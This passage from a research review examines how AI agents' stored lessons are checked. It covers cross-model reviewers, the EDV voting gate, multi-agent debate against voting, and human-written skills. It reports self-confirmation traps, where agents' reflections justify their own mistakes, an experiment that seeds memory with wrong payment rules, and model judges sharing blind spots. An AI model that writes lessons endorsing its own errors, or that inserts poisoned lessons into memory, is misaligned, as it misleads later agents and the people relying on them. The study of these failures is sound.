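- The Claude reviews have no raw output to check against. In one excluded round, 92 percent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the records. Song calls the remaining records unverified.
- Nobody checked the matching program's decisions by hand. It can credit a finding that names the right line but describes the wrong error, and it counts a real error that nobody planted as a false alarm.
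- The texts and planted errors were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first round were in English. The program compared keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.
- GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentioned the answer files, but it may have had access to them.

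These problems could shift the comparison in either direction, so the 14-point gain is tentative even before anyone applies it to lessons.

### What independent reviewers would have found

If two reviewers miss errors independently, the share they should find together is

r_A + r_B − r_A·r_B

Here r_A and r_B are the shares each finds alone. The last term removes the errors that both find, which the sum would otherwise count twice. Claude found 37.3 percent and GPT-5.4 found 42.7 percent, so the formula gives

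0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 = 0.641

If the two reviewers had missed errors independently of each other, together they would have found about 96 of the 150 errors (64.1 percent), but they found 85. Both reviewers caught 35 of the same errors, compared with an expected 24, and both missed 65, compared with an expected 54. This suggests that the reviewers share blind spots.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors because those errors are hard to find, even if the reviewers were trained differently. Suppose each reviewer finds 80 percent of the easy errors, which are half the total, and none of the hard ones. Each then finds 40 percent overall, and the formula predicts 64 percent for the pair. The pair actually finds only 48 percent, even if chance alone determines which easy errors each one misses. Song's pairs also found less than expected when the calculation was done separately for each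 text, so differences between texts cannot fully explain the shortfall, though differences between errors within a text might.

Song also compared which errors different sessions found. Of the errors that at least one of two Claude sessions found, both found 52.2 percent on average. When one session used Claude and the other GPT-5.4, the share was 46.1 percent. Changing the model made the findings somewhat more varied, although a difference in how many errors each reviewer finds can also reduce the overlap. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total share of errors found from 56.7 to 58.0 percent in the first round, which is discouraging for schemes that rely on several models to vote on a lesson.

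### False alarms from outdated knowledge

An outside reviewer can reject correct work because it doesn't know a recent fact. Song counted 1,995 false alarms by outside models and classed 187 of them, or 9.4 percent, as products of the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, presumably because its training data was older or different. Song's program sorted the alarms by keyword and nobody checked the results, so the figures are rough.

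Wrongly rejecting lessons about something new would do particular damage in a memory gate, because those lessons are often the most useful. Suppose an agent discovers that an airline's booking system has a new command for changing flights. A reviewer trained before the command existed may assume the agent made it up and reject the lesson, and the agent will have to rediscover the command. The reviewer should therefore see the tool response that shows the command working, and the gate could require it to accept such evidence over what it learned in training.

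A reviewer's severity rating is also a poor guide to whether an error is real. Outside models labelled 54.7 percent of their false alarms major or critical, compared with 28.2 percent for Claude. A gate that rejected lessons only for errors rated major or critical would still act on many false alarms.

### From documents to lessons

These experiments all test reviews of answers, code and documents, not of lessons for an agent's memory. Their results apply to such lessons only under certain conditions.

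The reviewer needs evidence that bears on the lesson, such as the trajectory or the payment rule. A reader can find a contradiction in a long tutorial from the text alone, but a lesson like "reorder the steps and retry" is too short to contradict itself. Giving outside models the original request did not clearly help in Song's experiment, but a request contains only what the user wanted, not what happened during the attempt.

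Song's reviewers looked for planted errors, which are probably easier for a model to catch than the mistakes it makes when writing its own lessons. An outside reviewer may therefore help more with real lessons than this experiment suggests, unless it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Shared values across models could likewise keep a reviewer from catching errors in lessons about what an agent should want.

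Finally, the gate has to use the reviewer's criticism to accept or reject each lesson. Around seven in ten findings by Song's outside reviewers matched no planted error. An editor can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but a gate that rejects a lesson after any objection would lose many correct lessons. Combining two reviewers, as in Song's best result, also combines their false alarms. Asking each reviewer to cite the event or rule that contradicts the lesson would make its objections easier to check.

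Song's experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one, because GPT-5.4 came from another company and may also have been the better reviewer. A direct test would use lessons that people had already labelled correct or wrong, and would give every reviewer the same trajectories and rules. It would compare the writer in a fresh session with a different model of similar accuracy, and with a stronger model from the writer's own family.

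## Storing a lesson only when several models agree on it

Zhu and colleagues published their method, Execute-Distill-Verify (EDV), in June 2026 and revised the paper in November. In EDV, one model writes lessons from real attempts at a task, and two others that attempted the task read the trajectories and vote on each lesson. A single rejection keeps a lesson out of memory. Zhu and colleagues used human labels to check the reviewers' decisions.

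### From four attempts to two votes

EDV draws on three models, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, and builds its memory before the agent starts work:

1. For each task, the program picks two of the models at random. Each attempts the task twice, without seeing the other's work.
2. The third model, called the distiller, compares the four trajectories, including the tools' responses. It picks the best attempt, putting compliance with the rules before accuracy and accuracy before efficiency.
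3. The distiller drafts up to five lessons. Its instructions require evidence from the logs for each one, and ask it to name the situation, the risk and the action to take.
4. The two models that attempted the task review each draft separately. Their instructions tell them to reject by default and to approve only specific, non-obvious lessons that the logs support. In tasks with tools, they also check that every function and argument in the lesson exists.
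5. The program stores a lesson only if both reviewers approve it. In the first version of the paper, lessons with one approval went into a private memory, but the revised method discards them.

The distiller can compare several attempts, which a model reflecting on a single attempt cannot do. Suppose three of the four attempts in the airline example use the certificate for payment and fail, while the fourth uses a card and succeeds. The comparison suggests that the payment method caused the failures, not the order of the steps. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the stored lesson is that certificates are invalid for changes to a reservation and that a credit or gift card should be used instead.

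*MemCollab* (2026), which also builds memory by comparing trajectories, explains why this should help. It treats a trajectory as a mix of the task's structure and the agent's habits, so a lesson drawn from one agent may preserve those habits. Comparing a good trajectory with a bad one should show what made the difference. But if both models assume that a certificate is acceptable, all four attempts fail in the same way and the distiller has no difference to learn from.

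EDV needs four attempts per task, one comparison and two reviews of each draft. That takes far less computation than FGSE's default of 80 runs per candidate. But EDV never tries a lesson out, so the reviewers can check whether the logs support it but not whether an agent would do better by following it.

### How often a stored lesson endorses an error

The trap rate is the share of stored lessons that are self-confirmation traps, meaning they endorse an error from the attempt. Zhu and colleagues measured it on a human-annotated subset of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests while following a written policy.

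| How the system built its memory | Traps among stored lessons |
|---|---|
| Direct reflection | 22% |
| ReasoningBank | 16% |
| ReasoningBank with several attempts per task | 11% |
| EDV | 5% |

The trap rate falls by half, to 11 percent, before a second model takes part. ReasoningBank uses one model, and its second variant compares several attempts by that model. EDV lowers the rate further, to 5 percent, but that drop could come from the mixture of models, the separate distiller or the vote, since the trap rate reflects the whole process.

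The paper does not report how many lessons these percentages are based on. If the annotators had read 100 lessons from each system, the 6-point difference between the last two rows would have a 95 percent interval of about −1.5 to 13.5 points, so it could be chance. The 17-point difference between direct reflection and EDV would be much less likely to be chance, with an interval of about 8 to 26 points. All the figures come from one retail domain, where a written policy and a database make many errors easy to identify.

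### What the vote keeps and discards

Zhu and colleagues tested the vote on its own by comparing the reviewers' decisions with human labels on the drafts. The two reviewers together approved 82 percent of the correct drafts and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 100 drafts, 80 of them correct. The other rows are calculations for comparison.

| Rule | Correct lessons stored | Wrong lessons stored | Gate precision | Gate recall | Error rejection |
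|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Store 68 at random | 54.4 | 13.6 | 80% | 68% | 32% |
| One reviewer approves (estimate) | 71.2 | 7.2 | 91% | 89% | 64% |
| Both approve, if their errors are independent | 63.4 | 2.6 | 96% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Both approve, observed | 65.6 | 2.4 | 96% | 82% | 88% |

The vote stores 11 more correct lessons and 11 fewer wrong ones than a random selection of the same size would. If only half the drafts had been correct, the same reviewers would have reached a precision of 87 percent.

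Adding a second reviewer keeps out about five more wrong lessons but also loses between five and six correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong lesson does at least as much harm as a correct one does good. In the small AppWorld test by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, correct skills helped far more than incorrect ones hurt, so a second reviewer would probably have done more harm than good there. A second reviewer looks more worthwhile where a wrong lesson could lead an agent to issue improper refunds.

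Losing some of these lessons may matter little. Zhu and colleagues told reviewers to reject obvious advice even when it is correct, so low recall partly reflects those instructions.

The table also implies that 3.5 percent of stored lessons are wrong. Every trap is a wrong lesson, so this figure should be at least as high as the trap rate, which is 5 percent. The two figures may come from different sets of lessons, or the difference may be chance, but it is impossible to tell which without the counts.

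### Did the reviewers share their mistakes?

If the reviewers' errors are independent, the chance that both approve a lesson is the product of their separate chances, as in the calculation for Song's reviewers. For EDV, this product is 79.2 percent for correct lessons and 12.8 percent for wrong ones. The table estimates a single reviewer's approval rates by assuming that both reviewers are equally strict, which means each would approve about 89 percent of correct lessons and 36 percent of wrong ones.

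Error rejection would stay at 64 percent if the reviewers always made the same mistakes, and would reach 87.2 percent if their mistakes were independent. The observed rate was 88 percent, so there is no sign that the reviewers shared errors on wrong lessons more often than they would by chance.

But the difference between 88 and 87.2 percent is too small to rule out that the reviewers' errors are moderately correlated. If the sample had 50 wrong lessons, for example, a 12 percent acceptance rate would mean 6 were accepted, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 percent. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the two reviewers would both accept about 20 percent of wrong lessons, which is within that range. The result also depends on the human labels, because a wrong lesson that convinced the annotators too would count as correct.

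The reviewers did agree more than expected on correct lessons. If they had been equally strict, they would have jointly rejected about 4 percent of correct lessons, compared with 1 percent under independence. This overlap raises the gate's recall, because the gate loses only one correct lesson when both reviewers reject the same one, instead of two when they reject different ones. The overlap could arise because both reviewers tend to reject obvious advice.

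It would be unusual for models to make nearly independent errors when judging wrong lessons. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models from different developers judge factual claims, some with a number or a name changed. Without any reference text, the models unanimously accepted 15.9 percent of the claims with a wrong number, 3.13 times the rate expected from independent errors. They unanimously accepted only 3.1 percent of the claims with a wrong name, but that was 18.13 times the expected rate. These figures cover only errors that GPT-4o could detect, so they exclude some of the hardest cases.

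The equivalent ratio for EDV is 0.94, but the ratios are not directly comparable because the maximum possible ratio is much higher when errors are rare. Two reviewers who each accept 36 percent of wrong lessons cannot exceed a ratio of 2.8, even if they make identical mistakes.

Access to evidence may explain part of the difference. When Zhou and Lin gave the same models trusted reference texts, the three never all accepted a claim with a wrong number or name. On a set of scientific claims, unanimous false acceptances fell from 10 of 190 to none, though the judges' errors were still correlated, at 0.11 to 0.25 depending on the reference text. EDV's reviewers work from the logs, so they are closer to the judges with references. But logs help less than trusted texts. A text that gives the correct year directly contradicts a wrong one, while a refused payment in a log could have several explanations.

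The reviewers also took part in the attempts they judge. A model that made an error may find a lesson that justifies it convincing, for the same reason that it made the error. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found that models were much less lenient toward their own work when it appeared in a new conversation, and EDV uses a separate reviewing prompt. An experiment could settle this by having two models that had not attempted the task review the same drafts.

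### Why more votes add little

Adding reviewers would keep out more wrong lessons but also reject more correct ones. If reviewers were independent and as accurate as those in EDV are estimated to be, three would let through 5 percent of wrong lessons, compared with 13 percent for two. Gate recall, the share of correct lessons that are stored, would fall to 70 percent with three reviewers and 56 percent with five.

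Shared errors reduce the benefit further. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, and estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives nearly the same number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

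Here n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Errors were even more strongly related among highly accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and that adding judges beyond five had a negligible effect. These studies concern judgments of answers, not lessons, but they suggest that two well-chosen reviewers may provide most of the benefit of a larger panel.

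Each additional check also creates another chance to reject a correct lesson by mistake. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) calls this accumulated verification noise and describes a way to measure it. The verifier checks a valid memory against the same evidence as before, but must also confirm two or four extra points known to be true. Because the memory is valid, any drop in approvals must come from the extra checks. A gate that requires evidence, the right scope, correct function names and a non-obvious insight runs the same risk with each reviewer.

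Repeated votes by one model are cheaper but cannot replace a different reviewer. *ConsistencyGate* asks the same model five times how well the source supports a fact, and stores the fact if the average score is at least 0.7 out of 1. In two sets of real conversations with planted errors, this lowered the share of false facts from 50 percent to 34.1 percent in one set and 36.7 percent in the other. Repetition evens out random variation in the scores, but a mistaken belief in the model will affect all five scores.

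The gate's recall was 58 percent in one set and 93 percent in the other. These figures are hard to interpret, because a random gate meant to admit 60 percent of facts has a listed recall of 90 and 83 percent. The experiment also tested facts, which a model can compare with a sentence in the conversation, whereas it has to infer an explanation of a failure.

### Removing or correcting a wrong lesson

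A lower trap rate matters only if traps change what agents do. Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing the wrong lesson and leaving the task alone, with 60 runs in each condition:

| Memory | Runs in which the error recurred |
|---|---|
| Wrong lesson present | 50% |
| Wrong lesson removed | 30% |
| Wrong lesson corrected | 20% |

Removing the lesson cut the error rate by 20 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 37 points. Correcting it cut the rate by a further 10 points, but the interval is −5 to 25, so the advantage over removal is uncertain. These intervals assume that every run is independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if the 60 runs repeat a small number of tasks.

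Without the lesson, the agent still made the error in 30 percent of runs, as one would expect if a prior had produced both the original error and the lesson that justified it. Keeping the lesson out of memory prevents it from strengthening the tendency, but the tendency remains in the model's weights. A correct lesson can counteract the tendency, but Zhao and colleagues found that agents often disregard lessons. This may be why a fifth of runs still went wrong after the correction.

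EDV's vote can only produce the result in the second row, because the reviewers approve or reject a draft but do not revise it. A check that sent a rejected lesson back with the reason might sometimes produce the result in the third row, but it would require another round of writing and review.

A correction helps more when the agent needs the information. *StateWise* (2026) changed one memory record that the agent needed for its task. The outcome score was 80.7 percent with the correct record and 38.7 percent with the wrong one. Removing the record raised the score only to 45.3 percent, because the agent still lacked the correct information. Removal therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement that correction did, compared with two thirds in Zhu and colleagues' test. The repair method proposed in *StateWise* reached 93.3 percent from the same wrong records. This is higher than the score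 with correct records, so the method must do more than restore the missing fact.

Deleting the record of a mistake can do harm if its consequences remain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), the researchers left an agent's error in place and added either a truthful note with the correct value or a neutral note of the same length. Agents recovered from the error in 66 percent of cases with the truthful note and 51 percent with the neutral one. When they instead made the record look clean while the error remained in the environment, agents did worse than with no edit. If a bad lesson has already led an agent to make a wrong change to a booking, a developer should remove or correct the lesson but keep the record of the change, with a note about what went wrong.

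In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues also tested contamination by adding wrong but coherent lessons to ReasoningBank's memory until these made up a tenth of it. The share of retail tasks solved on the first attempt fell from 82.5 to 77.2 percent. The added lessons included false payment rules, which may be more damaging than the typical wrong lesson.

### Which parts of the method raise success

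EDV combines several changes, so its success rate does not measure the value of the vote. Zhu and colleagues' comparisons separate some of them:

- Verification by the two reviewers adds 1.5 points to the success rate.
- EDV with a mixture of models scores 1.5 points higher than the best version in which a single model plays every role.
- Adding two reviewers to the baseline memory system raises its score by only 0.4 points.

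On 100 tasks, 1.5 points is one or two more successes, so each of these effects is small. Part of the gain from verification may also come from having a smaller memory, since the vote discards 32 of the 100 drafts in the rebuilt table.

The second comparison suggests that much of EDV's benefit does not depend on using different models. A developer with access to only one model could still have it make several attempts, compare them in a fresh session and vote on the drafts. The third comparison shows that reviewers add little when the rest of the system stays the same. They can remove bad lessons from the baseline's memory but cannot add good ones that its writer missed.

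The first version of the paper supports the same conclusion. A single model that learned from its own attempts solved 83.3 percent of the retail tasks. It solved 83.2 percent when it also verified its own lessons and 84.5 percent when an outside verifier checked them. With two models making the attempts, the rate was 85.9 percent, even when those models also wrote and checked the lessons. Zhu and colleagues argue that a verifier with only one trajectory has too little to compare a lesson against.

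In that version, the system also assigned each task to the model with the best record on similar work. Fixing one model as the solver lowered the retail score from 88.6 to 86.6 percent, so part of the headline gain came from choosing the right model, not from better lessons. The revised evaluation uses a single solver.

### New tasks and a growing memory

Most of the reported gains come from tasks that the models had already attempted while building the memory. A lesson can help on those tasks by recording a detail of the answer, as many of the skills did in the Zep experiments by Chalef, Evans and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested EDV on τ²-bench tasks that they had not used to build the memory. EDV solved 85.1 percent of them, compared with 81.1 percent for the best baseline. This is better evidence that the lessons carry over to new tasks, but the new tasks came from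 the same domains and followed the same policies, so the result doesn't show whether a lesson about one shop's returns would mislead an agent working for another shop.

The memory was also frozen during evaluation, so the agent could read lessons but not add any. The test therefore did not measure how errors build up over months of use. In a deployed system, the two models that attempt a task might both read from the shared memory. If a wrong lesson had passed an earlier vote, it could lead both models to make the same error and then to approve a new lesson that repeats it. Their mistakes would then become correlated even if their training had nothing in common.

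## Debate among critics about what a failure teaches

Reviewers who vote separately cannot learn from each other. In the airline example, one reviewer might notice the rule against travel certificates and reject the lesson about step order, but the other would never find out why. In a debate, several critics diagnose the failure, read each other's diagnoses and can change their minds before the program stores anything. This is meant to help critics pick up good points they missed, but they can also be persuaded by bad ones.

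### How Multi-Agent Reflexion works

Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, added debate to the Reflexion loop after rerunning Reflexion and finding that the agent's reflections often repeated or justified its original mistake. In one programming problem, a function named double_the_difference had to add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote in its reflection that the task was to double the difference between the elements, and its next attempt was even further off.

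In their system, Multi-Agent Reflexion (MAR), a group of critics replaces the single model that explains each failure:

1. The actor attempts the task, and the same evaluator as in Reflexion marks the attempt right or wrong.
2. After a failure, the program passes the actor's written reasoning to a judge, which asks each critic why the attempt failed.
3. The judge asks the critics whether they agree with each other, and they refine their diagnoses.
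4. If they still disagree, they argue for a second and final round.
5. The judge combines the debate into one "consensus reflection" with advice for the next attempt.
6. The program adds this text to the actor's memory, and the actor tries again.

Each critic has a persona, a short description of its role. For HotpotQA, a Verifier looks for evidence behind each claim, a Skeptic questions assumptions, a Logician checks that the answer matches exactly what was asked, and a Creative critic looks for unusual interpretations. For HumanEval, the critics are a senior engineer, a test engineer and a code reviewer.

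All of these roles use the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with different instructions. Ozer and colleagues themselves observe that agents with different personas often reason in the same way. In the airline example, a Skeptic may object to more of the agent's steps than a Verifier does, but both rely on the same training about what travel certificates can pay for.

### What MAR gained over Reflexion

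| Benchmark | First attempt only, or no reflection | Reflexion | MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100 difficult questions | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| HumanEval | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

MAR beat Reflexion by three questions on HotpotQA and about ten programming problems on HumanEval. Treating the two systems' results as independent samples gives 95 percent intervals for the difference of about −11 to 17 percentage points on HotpotQA and −3 to 15 on HumanEval. Both systems attempted the same problems, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but Ozer and colleagues don't report one.

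The HumanEval comparison may also be uneven, because MAR had up to three attempts per problem while the paper describes the Reflexion runs as having two. An extra attempt with a fresh verdict could by itself explain part of the gain.

MAR needed roughly 300 to 400 model calls per task, about three times as many as Reflexion. Ozer and colleagues did not test Reflexion with three times the calls, nor did they test critics who wrote diagnoses without reading each other's. The gain could therefore come from having more diagnoses rather than from debating them.

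Debate also depends on whether the verdict that starts it is correct. One HotpotQA question asked for a brewery in Escondido, California, and the reference answer was "Stone Brewing". The actor answered "Stone Brewing Co.", and the evaluator marked it wrong because the wording differed. The critics then had to explain a mistake that the actor hadn't made. By the fifth attempt, the actor was searching for lists of Escondido breweries and ran out of steps without giving an answer.

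### Debate and voting at equal cost

Researchers first used debate between models to improve answers. In the protocol Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and keeps or revises its own. After a few rounds, the program takes the majority answer. Du and colleagues reported better results than a single answer gave on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

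But a debate produces many answers, and taking the majority of many answers helps even without debate. The fairer comparison is with self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and a program picks the most common answer.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, using about six model calls per question. No debate method clearly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-consistency usually did better still. With GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 82.1 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for the 2023 protocol. Some of that gap comes from the prompts, because the debating agents had no instruction to reason step by step, and adding that instruction improved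 their results.

Debate did win on some benchmarks. The 2023 protocol scored 75.4 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly ahead of self-consistency at 74.0. AgentVerse beat a single step-by-step answer on HumanEval by 7.5 points, but it also runs the programs and shows the agents the results, so that tool may explain the gain.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared a single vote among five copies of a model with several forms of debate among them. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9 percent with voting and 73.8 percent with the best form of debate, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.4 and 69.9 percent. Voting also took less computation, since each copy answered only once. For Qwen, the whole difference comes from one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99 percent and that form of debate scored 76 percent. On the other six benchmarks, both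 methods averaged about 73 percent. Without the arithmetic test, Llama still scored about two points higher with voting.

The largest comparison, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), tested 23 open-weight models. It compared a three-round debate among three agents, which takes nine responses, with a vote over nine separate answers. Across four automatically scored tasks, the average scores were 80.4 percent for a single answer, 84.4 percent for debate and 84.8 percent for voting. Voting was significantly better than debate on one task, and the other three showed no clear difference. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), mostly because each agent reread the others' responses.

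Two other sources also report little benefit from debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with wins and losses that mostly cancelled out. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a workshop study in which debate scored 1.3 points higher at equal compute, a difference within the margin of error. In that study, a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model beat every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. A developer with the budget for a panel of critics might do better with one stronger reviewer.

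Long debates can also fail because the transcript fills the context window. In some of Ferreira and colleagues' runs, this left no room for a reply, so the agents returned empty answers. In one comparison, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, and the gap disappeared when the researchers enlarged the window. Critics who debate a failed attempt must also read its trajectory, so they may reach the limit sooner.

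### Why talking may not help on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a set of counts, to which the agent adds the answers it reads. In simplified form, its new belief in the correct answer is

p′ = (pn + c) / (n + m)

Here p is the agent's old belief, n is the number of answers that belief counts for, m is the number of answers the agent reads, and c is how many of those are correct. Suppose p is 0.6 and n is 10, and the agent reads five answers from copies of itself. On average three are correct, so p′ is (6 + 3)/15, which is 0.6 again. Individual agents may become more or less accurate, but the expected belief stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

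This model assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments behind them. People who favour debate expect more of agents, so the proof shows that debate needs something to favour correct answers over wrong ones, not that debate is useless. To see how much this could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to make agents keep any correct answer they gave. In five-round debates, Qwen's average rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent. A real system has no answer key, but a tool result or a written rule could partly replace one.

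### Mixing models and personas

Zhang and colleagues found that debate worked better when each response came from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, chosen at random. With the 2023 protocol, the mixture averaged 76.7 percent across nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9 for Llama alone. Another method, AgentVerse, did worse with the mixture than with GPT-4o-mini alone. The mixed debates were compared with single-model debates and single-model answers, and these comparisons don't rule out that a vote by the same two models would have brought the same gain.

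Ferreira and colleagues ran that missing comparison with 80 teams of three different models. The teams averaged 88.4 percent when they debated and 89.4 percent when they voted. This difference was statistically significant and appeared again on a second set of questions. Mixed teams corrected a wrong first majority 64 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for teams of identical models. Combining different models does seem to help debate, but voting can benefit from it too.

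In the same study, even three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on three of the tasks, compared with debate without personas. More varied personas lowered it somewhat less. These results may not apply to MAR, because the personas were deliberately strange (one spoke in Zen riddles) and the models were small. Choi and colleagues used more sensible roles, such as a doctor and a psychologist for medical questions, and debate scored up to 84.2 percent compared with 82.4 for voting, although voting stayed ahead on school mathematics.

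### How critics come to agree

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that agents can change their answers without being given new evidence. Three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer changed from "pleasure" to "laughter". Each agent explained its change by saying that it had considered the others' views.

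Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured this tendency in teams of ten copies of the same small model. After each round, the agents read the others' answers, along with their stated confidence and a shortened version of their reasoning. For comparison, other agents revised their answers without reading anyone else's. On difficult exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7 percent after debate and 66.7 percent after revising alone. On mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7 percent after debate and 48.3 percent alone. Llama-3.1-8B showed no significant difference on either benchmark.

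In the debates on exam questions, Qwen agents gave the previous round's most common answer 85.5 percent of the time, though this figure does not show how often doing so was a mistake. They abandoned 12.9 percent of their right answers for wrong ones and corrected 18.9 percent of their wrong answers. If about 60 percent of their answers were right, roughly 7.7 in every 100 answers would become wrong and 7.6 would become right, so the changes would nearly cancel out, as the martingale model predicts.

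Smaller panels reduced conformity only slightly. On the mathematics problems, Qwen agents followed the majority 69 percent of the time when they read two other answers and 73 percent when they read nine. Agents also favored the most confident answer, but it was always listed first, so they may have been responding to its position. The program cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens, which may have left too little argument to judge. Critics with room to explain a diagnosis might follow the majority less often.

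Conformity among reviewers can make a rule that requires unanimity as lenient as a majority vote. By the earlier estimate, three reviewers like EDV's, who vote separately and must all approve, would let through 5 percent of wrong lessons and 70 percent of correct ones. If the three talked first and a lone dissenter always gave way to the other two, they would always appear unanimous but would let through 30 percent of wrong lessons and 97 percent of correct ones.

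### Three critics with one assumption

Critics can also agree on a wrong lesson without any pressure to conform. Suppose the booking system in the airline example returns only "payment failed", and three critics with MAR's personas read the log and all assume that a valid certificate can pay for anything the airline sells.

The Verifier correctly notes that the agent tried to pay before the customer had confirmed the new flight. The Logician adds that confirmation normally comes before payment. The Skeptic asks whether the certificate might have expired, and the others point to its expiry date in the log. The Skeptic withdraws the objection, and the judge writes that the agent must confirm the flight before paying with the certificate.

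None of the critics asked whether certificates can pay for changes at all. The lesson still looks well tested, because it cites a real event and survived an objection. A second round would probably not have raised the payment question, but one critic with the airline's payment rules could have settled it. Ferreira and colleagues mention earlier research in which debate helped most clearly when the participants had different information. A developer could therefore give one critic the written policy and another a successful attempt at a similar task, instead of giving them all the same log.

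### What the judge leaves out

A good debate can still produce a bad lesson if the judge misreports it. In MAR, the judge is the same model as the actor, so it probably favors the same explanations and may settle on the one it would have written without any critics.

The closest evidence comes from debates about answers. Choi and colleagues tested a design in which a central agent read the other agents' responses and wrote the new answer in each round. This design had the lowest averages of any they tried, and both models did worse with it than with a single answer. Nearly all of Qwen's loss was on two mathematics tasks.

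Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, found a similar problem with a judge that read a debate between two opposing agents. Their model, Pangu-7B, solved 61.7 percent of a set of difficult mathematics problems with a single answer, 67.8 percent when it critiqued and revised its answer, 62.1 percent when several agents debated and the most common final answer won, and 48.4 percent when the judge decided. The judge may not have caused the low score, because one of the two agents had to argue against the first answer even when it was right. Neither paper compares the judge's decisions with the answers it would have given alone, so the idea that judges fall back on their own priors is still a guess.

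A summary can also hide disagreement. Ozer and colleagues write that MAR's judge selects the most coherent proposal that fits the task. A complete but wrong explanation about step order may look more coherent than a critic's unproven suspicion about the payment method. If the judge stores only the explanation it selected, a later agent cannot tell whether all four critics agreed or one objected. The reflection can include the debate log for some tasks, which may preserve some objections, but Ozer and colleagues don't measure how often a correct minority view is lost.

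A simple remedy would be to store the main objection with the lesson. A note such as "one critic suspected the payment method, not tested" would give the next agent a reason to try a credit card if the first plan failed. But the note would take up space in the context window, and the agent might ignore it.

### Debate about lessons and debate about answers

The comparisons between debate and voting all concern answers, and debate could have an advantage for lessons. A program can count how many agents chose option B, but it can't easily count diagnoses written in different words. Critics may also notice separate parts of a problem, and a judge can combine these in a way that voting can't. To vote on lessons, a system first needs drafts that reviewers can approve or reject, as in EDV.

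Results for longer texts are mixed. When Choi and colleagues had agents debate news summaries, the best summary's overlap with a reference text hardly changed from round to round. Ferreira and colleagues had agents write biographies and found that 55.6 percent of the checkable claims were correct after debate, compared with 64.6 percent for nine biographies written separately. But the second figure pools the claims from all nine texts, so it doesn't describe any single biography that a system could store.

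MAR applies debate to text in memory, and Luo and colleagues list three other works that divide reflection among several agents. But MAR's results can't isolate the effect of debate on a lesson. Its scores measure whether a later attempt at the same problem succeeded, which can happen even when the stored diagnosis is wrong, as in Reflexion's desk-lamp example. They also don't measure whether the lesson would help with a different problem.

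A direct test would give the same critics the same failed attempts, but let critics read each other's diagnoses in only half of the panels. The same judge would then write every lesson, and each panel would get the same number of model calls. People who knew the true cause of each failure would label the lessons without knowing which panels had debated. They would also record any correct diagnosis that a critic raised but the judge left out.

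## Human writing, editing and approval of notes

In the imagined debate about the airline booking, all three critics lacked the same fact. An airline employee who knew it could have written the note herself: "Certificates cannot pay for changes to a reservation." She could also have told the model that the payment method was the mistake and let it write the note, or read the model's draft about the order of the steps and rejected it.

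A person who writes notes for an agent has to know something the agent doesn't. Someone who corrects an agent has to know the right answer but doesn't have to turn it into advice. An approver has to find any mistake in a text that already sounds reasonable, often in a minute or two. Success at one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence of success at the others.

The human-written notes that researchers have tested are mostly skills and instruction files. These are longer than a typical lesson and cover a whole type of task or a whole software project.

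### Skills written by people

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task comes with a program that checks the result and with curated skills, which people selected or wrote. Agents attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent with the skills. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

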